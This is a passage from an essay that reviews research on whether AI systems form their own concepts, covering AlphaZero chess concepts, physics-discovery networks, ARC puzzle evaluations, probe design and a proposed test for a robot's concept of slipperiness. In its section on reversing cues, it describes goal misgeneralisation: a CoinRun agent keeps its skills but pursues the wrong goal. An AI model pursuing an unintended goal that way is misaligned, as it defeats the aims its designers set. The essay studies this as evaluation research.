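*Language writ large* stresses that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the ability that lets people connect words to the things they refer to. A language model trained only on text connects "slippery" to "ice", "fall" and "careful", which are also just words. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary would have the same difficulty, because every definition would be in Chinese. On this view, the model's concept comes from people who have walked on ice, and only they can say what it refers to.

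The usual reply is that people borrow most of their concepts too. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the ratings study, note that people can acquire concepts from language alone as well as through their senses and movements. For example, someone who grew up in the tropics can read about black ice and then walk carefully on their first winter morning in Norway. Xu and Peng's team cite research showing that people born with little or no sight can represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that a lack of grounding doesn't automatically rule out language models as models of the human mind. On its account, the useful test is whether they explain human behaviour badly, especially for concepts where grounding should matter.

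This is a good argument that a borrowed concept can be a real one. The visitor to Norway clearly knows something about ice before stepping on any. But the visitor has slipped on other things and can connect the description of black ice to that experience. A text-only model has no such experience, and it makes up for this by training on an enormous amount of text. Xu and Peng's team cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3.

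The reply also leaves open whether a machine could have formed the concept first. A student can understand gravity well without being able to work out the theory as Newton did. Whoever first grouped ice with oil and wet clay had no written descriptions to learn from. Because a language model learns from such descriptions, its success is little evidence of whether it could have formed the concept without them. To find out, we need systems that couldn't have learned the concept from people.

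### Human concepts without human games

AlphaZero's neural network starts with random connections and learns by playing against itself. For each position, it outputs a probability for every move and a forecast of the result. A search program uses the network to explore possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network to better predict both the result of the game and the moves the search favoured.

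McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They wrote 116 concepts as short programs, such as one that checks whether a player still has both bishops. They also used parts of the scoring formula from Stockfish 8, a chess program built on human knowledge. For each concept, they trained a simple probe to predict its value from the network's activations. They compared this with probes of the raw board and of the untrained network, to check that the probe was picking up something that training had added.

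Many concepts were hard to read from the network for roughly the first 32,000 of its million training steps, and then became much easier. To find out which ones mattered to AlphaZero, the researchers approximated its forecast with a weighted sum, much like the linear reward in IRL:

forecast ≈ tanh(w·c)

Here c is a list of concept values, w is a list of weights, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. When c contained only the difference in the number of each type of piece, after about 128,000 steps the weights settled near the values beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen.

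AlphaZero learned these piece values without being told them, but its input already marked where each type of piece stood. It was given the category "queen" and had to learn how much queens matter. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) are better examples of discovery, because the network has to work them out from the arrangement of the whole board. They began to contribute to the forecast after 8,000 training steps, later than piece values, and became much more important from about 32,000.

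The network didn't use everything the probes could read. They could read Stockfish's measure of "imbalance" in the early layers but not at the end of the network's main body, and it contributed almost nothing to the forecast.

The match with human concepts was also incomplete. As AlphaZero improved, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to predict from the network and then harder again. When the researchers broke the activations of later layers into recurring patterns without using human labels, most of the patterns had no clear explanation. A probe can detect only a concept that someone has already defined in code, so the network may have had others that the researchers didn't test for.

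Separate training runs didn't always produce the same preferences either. In one well-known opening, experts consider two replies equally good. Two runs put about 90% of their probability on the first reply, and two others put nearly as much on the second. If copies of the same program can develop such different preferences, we can't assume that every good learner will think about chess the same way.

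### Chess concepts that people lacked

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for useful concepts that don't appear in human games. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that another player can learn and apply, and represents it as a direction in the network's activations.

They found these directions by comparing AlphaZero's chosen line of play with weaker lines that its search had considered. If z⁺ is the list of activations at some point in the chosen line and z⁻ is the list at the same point in a weaker one, the method makes

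|v₁| + |v₂| + …

as small as possible while keeping v·z⁺ higher than v·z⁻ at every step. Suppose a position had only three activations, with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in the chosen line and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 in the weaker one. The first activation is enough to favour the chosen line, so v can ignore the other two. For plans that work by avoiding something, the method reverses the comparison.

One of AlphaZero's layers has 16,384 activations. Many directions in that layer could separate a single pair of lines of play by chance, so the researchers compared the chosen line with several weaker ones that branched off at different moves. SkillWrapper also learns from contrasts, but it needs a foundation model to explain them. This method instead searches AlphaZero's own activations.

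Many of the resulting directions were still useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in three ways:

- **Late learning.** They searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. This favours concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training.
- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of the network that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, to see whether it improved more than it did after training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
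- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns of activity that human games produce in AlphaZero's network, and then from the patterns that AlphaZero's own games produce. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Together, the last two filters left fewer than 2% of the candidates. An earlier version of the network learned the surviving concepts quickly. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

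The novelty filter shows that the patterns typical of AlphaZero's games describe the direction better than the patterns typical of human games. This doesn't rule out that a person has had the idea, because a player might have understood a concept but rarely had the chance to use it.

The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

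| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles in total before studying the concepts and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Each grandmaster studied different concepts and had only about four puzzles per concept in each test, so a small difference in difficulty between the tests could easily change a score.

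The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it is less likely with players who constantly search for unusual ideas. When the researchers taught the earlier networks, they also trained them on random positions to check for general improvement. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. They describe the result as a proof of concept, which seems about right.

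One of the puzzles illustrates what AlphaZero had found. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into pushing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated to the same central square. The pawn move weakened the opposing king's position, which made a later queen sacrifice work. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination was new to this grandmaster, whose score on that concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

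The researchers admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with another puzzle for the same concept. We can usually say why ice and oil belong together, but here the best evidence for a shared idea is that learning some examples helps with others. There is also some evidence that AlphaZero uses the directions in its network that represent these concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that strengthening a concept's direction changes how AlphaZero plays.

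### Machines that look for physical quantities

Some programs search for hidden quantities in physics, a task closer to the problem of slipperiness. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018) introduced one called SciNet. As *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019) explains, SciNet has two parts. An encoder compresses observations into a few numbers. A decoder then receives those numbers and a question, and must answer without seeing the observations. The numbers must therefore contain everything about the system needed to answer the question.

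In one test, SciNet received a series of positions of a simulated pendulum that was gradually losing energy, and had to predict its position at a later time. It could use up to three numbers to describe the pendulum. It used two to represent the strength of the restoring force and the damping, and left the third unused. Damping is the resistance that slows the pendulum, so it is closely related to friction, and nobody had labelled it for SciNet.

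SciNet learned what to store without being told, but its designers had removed nearly everything else it might have stored. They simulated pendulums that differed only in the two quantities SciNet found. They gave it exact positions, so it didn't have to find the pendulum in a video, and they asked a question whose answer depended on both quantities. The training also favored numbers that vary independently. *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* therefore goes too far when it describes SciNet as working without constraints or previous knowledge.

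According to Li, Gu and Wu (2024) in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, machine-learning programs can usually find concepts when given the equations, or equations when given the concepts, but scientists often have to find both at once. The researchers extended SciNet with a network that learns how the hidden quantities change over time. From simulated data, it recovered versions of Copernicus's sun-centred model, Newton's law of gravity and two results from quantum mechanics. The answers were easy to check because these discoveries are famous, but for the same reason the researchers already knew which observations would be enough to recover them.

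The program in *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach and builds explicit formulas. It analyses noisy data from simulated mechanics experiments, defines new quantities when they are useful, and uses them to state general laws. For example, it can define something equivalent to mass by how far an object stretches a spring. It then rediscovered Newton's second law and the conservation of energy. The paper's subtitle describes the system as having no prior physical knowledge. Nobody gave it a concept of mass, but its designers did supply the experiments, the measurements of position and time, and the mathematical operations for building formulas.

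An experiment such as the tilting-board test would be a good way for a program to define slipperiness. However, someone would first have to include a tilting board among the experiments, probably because they already knew what it measured.

### What games and simulations make easier

AlphaZero comes closest to forming abstractions independently. People gave it the rules, the pieces, the goal and the search method, but not the concept of king safety or the plans that surprised the grandmasters. SciNet also formed its own internal quantities, though in a world with little else to find. Language models can apply concepts more widely than either, but they learned from text in which people had already used those concepts.

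Chess is an unusually good setting for discovering things because every game ends in a clear win, loss or draw. A robot that falls in a kitchen may have slipped, tripped or had a weak motor, and it has to work out which before it can learn anything about the floor.

AlphaZero could also practise almost without limit. Its training used 4,096 positions in each of a million steps, a total of about 4 billion, including any repeats. Children need several falls to learn to avoid a foam pit, and a robot that needed even a few thousand falls would be expensive to repair. Unlike a chess position, friction isn't fully visible. It also changes when someone mops the floor, while chess pieces move by the same rules in every game.

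A robot can practise in simulated kitchens, where it can fall any number of times without damage. It might discover slipperiness from those falls, as SciNet discovered damping, but the concept would not be entirely its own, because people had already written a coefficient of friction into the simulator for every pair of surfaces.

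## What would count as evidence of a new abstraction?

Suppose a robot has practised in a simulated kitchen, and its builders say it has formed a concept of slipperiness. They could offer five kinds of evidence, which the table lists from weakest to strongest, with the simpler explanation each one rules out.

| Evidence | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The robot succeeds on new floors | It memorised the floors it trained on |
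| It succeeds where the usual cue points the wrong way | It relies on that cue |
| It uses what it learned in a new task after little practice | Its knowledge works only for walking |
| Changing a variable inside it changes its behaviour as predicted | The variable is a by-product that the robot doesn't use |
| An audit of its training finds no human source for the concept | People gave it the concept, taught it or passed it on through data |

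The builders need all five to support the full claim. An audit, for example, can only establish where a concept came from, so they also need evidence that the robot has one.

### Solving new problems

Success on unfamiliar problems is the most common evidence for abstraction. The best-known such problems are the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier set in which every puzzle centres on a simple idea, such as "inside and outside".

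Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the 480 ConceptARC puzzles to three AI models and asked each for its rule as well as its answer. The models received the grids as tables of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. OpenAI's o3 got 76% right when it could run Python code, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures. The team then compared the stated rules with those the puzzles' designers had intended. The rule was wrong or worked for an unintended reason in about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% of those from Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% of those from people.

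In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often, sort them by the digits that stood for them and take the second. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but the digits are arbitrary. Giving red a different digit could have changed Claude's answer without changing the puzzle.

The comparison with people is rough. The team couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people wrote for correct answers and didn't test people on tables of digits. A stated rule may also differ from whatever produced the answer, although the models' grids followed their rules in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

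Accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. When o3 saw the puzzles as pictures, it produced the right grid for only 29% of them but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often found the rule but failed to apply it, much as a robot might recognise that a floor is slippery but lack the coordination to cross it.

One correct answer is weak evidence of a reliable rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026) tested newer models on 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It solved 63% of the individual grids. If its mistakes had been random and equally likely on every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles (0.63¹⁰). So it seems to have had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a rule that only sometimes worked for many others.

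Having just three examples may explain part of this. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a much smaller network from scratch. It fully solved 2% of the puzzles after learning from three examples of each, and 58% after learning from 24.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests more directly whether a system can learn unfamiliar rules. It puts the system in small game-like environments without instructions, where the system has to discover both the rules and the aim by acting. A high score would be good evidence that the system can work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. It wouldn't show which categories the system used, because the score depends only on what the system achieves.

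To learn more, researchers would have to examine the system's rules, as Beger and colleagues did for ConceptARC. Their preliminary experiments with the original ARC and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, suggest that models have become too closely fitted to the usual digit codes there too.

### Reversing the usual cue

A robot that treats shiny floors as slippery can succeed on any number of new floors, as long as the slippery ones are shiny. Experiments with video games show how easily this kind of shortcut can be mistaken for an abstract concept.

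In the game CoinRun, a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go right. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

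The score alone could have made the problem look like partial success. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, since a character running right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

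To separate colour from shape, Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour. This wasn't really a mistake, because nothing in its training had indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered.

More varied training helps, but the amount needed differs from case to case. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find them anywhere. In a maze where the reward was cheese near one corner, however, Langosco's agent kept using the location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training.

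A fair test of slipperiness has to take into account what the robot experienced in training. If shine and slipperiness always went together, a failure would show that the training was ambiguous, not that the robot couldn't learn the difference.

### A test with forty floors

Once the robot has had varied training, a tester could prepare 40 floors it has never encountered, ten for each combination of shiny or dull with slippery or grippy. For example, clean linoleum can be shiny and grippy, while dusty linoleum is dull and slippery. The tester measures the friction of each floor and leaves out borderline cases. Two floors can look identical but differ in friction, so the tester lets the robot push a small block across each floor before judging whether the floor is slippery.

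The table shows how many floors three imaginary robots would get right. One relies on shine alone. Another also relies on shine but has learned that dusty floors are slippery, and all the dull, slippery floors in this test happen to be dusty. The last one detects slipperiness.

| Floors (ten of each) | Shine only | Shine and dust | Slipperiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny and slippery | 10 | 10 | 10 |
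| Shiny and grippy | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Dull and slippery | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Dull and grippy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 40 |

The shine-only robot scores 50%, the same as a robot that guesses or calls every floor slippery. Real robots make errors, so the tester needs a pass mark below 40. The probability of getting at least 28 right by guessing is

[C(40, 28) + C(40, 29) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.008

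where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k floors out of 40. A score of 28 or more would therefore happen by luck about 0.8% of the time. A robot that usually follows shine but sometimes slips up is even less likely to reach 28, because its scores vary less around 20. The calculation assumes that the judgements are independent, so the tester needs 40 separate floors and can't use 40 spots on the same few tiles.

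The shine-and-dust robot would still pass easily with 30 correct answers, so the tester should also check the score on the 20 floors where shine misleads. That robot gets ten of them right, and a guesser has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more. Adding slippery surfaces that were absent from the training, such as talc or loose gravel, would also make it less likely that a robot could pass with a list of special cases.

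### Using the concept for something else

A robot could correctly predict the block's motion on all 40 floors without having a variable for friction. It could watch the block slow down and extrapolate the rest of its motion, much as astronomers could extend a planet's path before anyone understood gravity.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap between accurate prediction and learning the underlying law in a network trained on simulated orbits. The network predicted planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had already learned Newton's laws should have needed few examples. This one predicted the forces poorly, and the law of gravity implied by its predictions made no physical sense. The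 implied law also changed from one set of data to another, which suggests that the network had learned a collection of rules that each work only in particular cases.

Their general method is to teach a model many small tasks that depend only on the suspected concept, then observe how it extends each one to new cases. In the simplest version, they calculate two numbers:

- R is the probability that the model gives the same answer for two cases that the concept treats as the same.
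- D is the probability that it gives different answers for two cases that the concept treats as different.

For the 40 floors, each small task could randomly assign "yes" or "no" to the slippery floors and, separately, to the grippy floors. The robot sees one shiny, slippery floor and one dull, grippy floor with their answers, and has to answer for the rest. Half the time the two answers are the same, so it should give that answer for every floor. Otherwise it has to decide how to divide the floors. A robot that divides them by slipperiness gets R = 1 and D = 0.5, the best possible result here. One that divides them by shine gets R = 0.75 and D = 0.25. One that always answers "no" also gets R = 1, but its D is 0, which is why the method needs both numbers.

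Vafa and colleagues found similar weaknesses in models trained on the board game Othello. The models tended to group positions by their legal next moves, although positions with the same legal moves can have different pieces on the board.

A good new task for the robot would be one where friction matters but walking doesn't, such as choosing how hard to grip a bottle. If the robot holds a bottle between two fingers, friction at each finger can support at most µN, where N is the force of the squeeze. The two together have to support the weight, so the robot needs a squeeze of at least

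N = mg / (2µ)

A half-kilogram bottle with a friction coefficient of 0.4 needs a grip force of about 6 newtons. If soap lowers the coefficient to 0.2, the bottle needs about 12. A robot that has walked on slippery floors could get five practice grips and then try to hold new bottles that it has only seen sliding down a wet tray. An identical robot that has never walked on slippery floors would get the same practice and the same test. If the first robot drops far fewer bottles, its experience with floors has probably helped.

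The tester should also change one surface at a time, because friction depends on both surfaces in contact. If the tester puts rubber feet under one cardboard box, the robot should predict that the box will slide less far on a polished floor, and its predictions for the other boxes should not change. Similarly, wetting the floor should not change the robot's predictions about gripping a dry bottle, because the floor does not affect the friction between the bottle and the robot's fingers.

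Xie, Gao and Zhu (2020), in *Generalized Inverse Planning*, say that the preferences a machine learns by watching people should be similarly flexible. Someone who knows how to fold a T-shirt can also fold a hoodie, despite its different outline. A fixed reward can fail after a much smaller change. In one example, the penalty needed to keep an agent out of a bad state triples when a single probability in its environment rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

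### Reading the variable

Even if the robot passes these tests, its behaviour doesn't show what inside it produced the result. Researchers usually start by looking with a probe, but the probe may have learned the concept itself rather than found it in the robot.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a check for this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave the same kind of probe a control task in which every word had a random tag, so "ice" might always count as a verb. ELMo had no reason to learn the random tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which. They define a probe's selectivity as

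selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the more complex probe is so flexible that its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task.

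Researchers still use this check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' inner workings, describes it as a guard against probes that succeed through their own capacity. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could have done well just by detecting how far a language model had got in its reasoning, so the paper's control gives every state at the same stage the same random label. For the robot, a tester could give each level of shine a random label and check that the slipperiness probe does much better than a probe trained on those labels.

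The random-label control isn't perfect. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads information from a language model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper argues that a high score on random labels doesn't guarantee that the probe learned them by itself, because the model's representations may help.

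Researchers can also look for groups in a network's activity without training a probe. Mondorf and colleagues measured how often Qwen3.5-27B's representation of a puzzle was closer to that of a puzzle with the same property than to that of one without it. In the middle layers, this happened 73.4% of the time for the operation required, such as recolouring or removing an object, and 64.5% for concepts such as "inside and outside", compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure for operations fell only to 71.6%, so the model seems to group puzzles mainly by what the solver has to do. But the researchers note that they didn't change these representations, so they can't say whether the model relies on them.

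### Changing the variable

To find out whether a robot uses a variable, you have to change the variable and see whether the robot's behavior changes. Patching, a common technique, replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another run. Another technique pushes the activity in a chosen direction, as researchers did with AlphaZero's chess concepts.

Suppose a selective probe reads a friction coefficient of 0.4 as the robot looks at a box on a table. The tester shifts the robot's activity until the probe reads 0.2 and leaves the real box and table alone. If the variable represents friction, physics predicts what the robot should now expect:

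- A box pushed at 1 metre per second should slide about 25 cm instead of 13, because the distance is v²/(2µg).
- The box should start to slide when the table tilts to about 11° instead of 22°, because µ = tan θ.
- A half-kilogram bottle should need a squeeze of about 12 newtons instead of 6, if the tester makes the same change while the robot considers a bottle.

These figures are based on static and kinetic friction being equal, which is close enough for a test. The robot's estimates of weight and colour should stay the same. A shift of the same size in a random direction should not produce the same pattern. If it does, the tester may only have disrupted the network.

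Getting all three predictions right would be impressive because they follow different formulas and only friction connects them. A variable that meant "be careful" might also make the robot squeeze harder, but there would be no reason for it to double the expected slide.

The tester also has to check the part of the network that controls behaviour. Langosco's agents had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward, and in CoinRun the two learned different substitutes for the coin. A probe could find a seemingly important variable in the second component that explains little about why the agent ran right.

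### An agent that forms its own labels

One published definition of having a concept combines an internal test with a test of behaviour. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple agent that learns about 27 objects. The objects differ in mass, size and electric charge, each with three possible values, but the agent knows each object only by a number from 1 to 27. It can perform six experiments, two for each property. To find an object's mass, it can put the object on a scale or hit it and watch how fast it moves. The agent predicts an outcome and rewards itself if the prediction is right.

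The agent uses a method called projective simulation, in which a decision is a random walk through a network of memories. Each walk goes from an object to one of nine blank labels and then to a prediction. The probability of stepping from i to j is

P(j | i) = h(i, j) / (sum of h(i, k) over every possible next step k)

where h is the strength of a link. A correct prediction strengthens the links that led to it. After many rounds, a label that began with no meaning may come to stand for something like "heavy".

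Ried and colleagues say that a set of labels represents a variable if the labels are mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, meaning that the agent links every object strongly to exactly one of them. The labels "light", "medium" and "heavy" meet this condition because every object has one mass. The researchers also require that several experiments depend on the same variable. If only one experiment did, the label would just be a copy of its result.

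The agents met the definition fairly well. The researchers counted the variables from the links inside 20 agents and found an average of 3.00, which is the true number. They then withheld one combination of object and experiment during training, and the agents predicted its outcome correctly 69% of the time, give or take 25 points, compared with 33% by chance. An agent that knows how an object responds to a blow can use the label the two experiments share to predict the object's weight on a scale.

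Simpler agents without the layer of labels did no better than chance on the missing combination, but they reached about 90% accuracy on the trained combinations within 10,000 rounds. The agents with labels trained for 5 million rounds. Judged by learning speed alone, the agents that had formed no concepts would have looked better.

The definition would work for slipperiness if the experiments were tilting a board and shoving a box. However, the agent can't recognise a heavy object it has never handled, because an object's number doesn't indicate its mass. The researchers also compare their agents with a demanding standard from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that someone with the concept "red" must be able to combine it freely with other concepts, as in "red van" and "red house". They claim only that their agents partly meet this standard, since each label applies to several objects.

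### Auditing what people supplied

A robot could pass every test described so far because its builders gave it the concept. The A1 walking robot, for example, received the true friction coefficient in training, so even a perfect score on the 40 floors would not show that it had discovered slipperiness.

An auditor would check whether any input, label or reward referred to friction or slipping, and whether the robot learned from text or captions. The auditor would also check whether the simulator varied little except friction, and whether a sensor already divided sideways force by load. The auditor could then remove a suspected source of the concept, retrain the robot and see whether the variable still appeared.

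Later work on orbits shows that small changes to a network's setup can greatly affect what it learns. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) made three changes to the kind of network Vafa's team had used. They let it use exact coordinates, whereas the earlier network had sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started without any information about which bins were neighbours. They added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how much of a planet's past the network could use. With a long history, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, but with a very short one it came to represent forces, as Newton did.

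None of these changes built gravity into the network, so it deserves some credit for finding the forces. But Liu and colleagues knew what kind of law they were looking for. In Newton's physics, a planet's last two positions are enough to predict the next one over a short interval, and they say this inspired them to vary how much history the network received. An engineer could help a robot find friction in the same way, by limiting its input to the last moment of a slide.

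The setup also helped Ried's agent. Each experiment depended on exactly one property and always gave the same result for the same object. The number of labels matched the number of values the agent had to find, although preliminary tests suggested that extra labels would slow it only slightly. A real robot would rarely have such tidy experiments. For example, how far a box slides when struck depends on both its mass and its friction.

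The tests also rely on human concepts. The tester could build the 40 floors only because people already know about slipperiness and the cues that go with it. If a robot formed a category that nobody had named, testers would have to identify it before they could separate it from its cues. With AlphaZero, researchers instead checked whether another player could learn an unfamiliar concept from examples.

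### What would count against the concept

A few mistakes would be weak evidence that an AI lacks the concept of slipperiness, since people misjudge slippery floors too. A robot might also correctly judge how slippery a bottle is and still drop it because its hand is weak.

A consistent pattern of mistakes would be more serious, provided the robot had varied training and could watch something slide before each judgement. If nearly all its errors were on floors where shine is misleading, it would be detecting shine. If it expected the box with rubber feet to slide as far as the plain cardboard one, it would have a category of slippery floors but would have missed that sliding also depends on the box.

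The new tasks could show that a robot had learned something other than slipperiness. If it dropped as many bottles as a robot with no experience of slippery floors, it might have learned only how to walk on them. If it squeezed a dry bottle harder whenever it stood on a wet floor, it would probably have learned caution. Researchers could confirm this by shifting the robot's internal variable, if the shift shortened its steps but didn't change its predictions about sliding boxes.

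If the variable disappeared when the builders stopped supplying friction values in training, this failed audit would count against the claim that the robot discovered slipperiness on its own. The robot trained with those values could still have a good concept of slipperiness, but it would have learned it from people, as most of us did.
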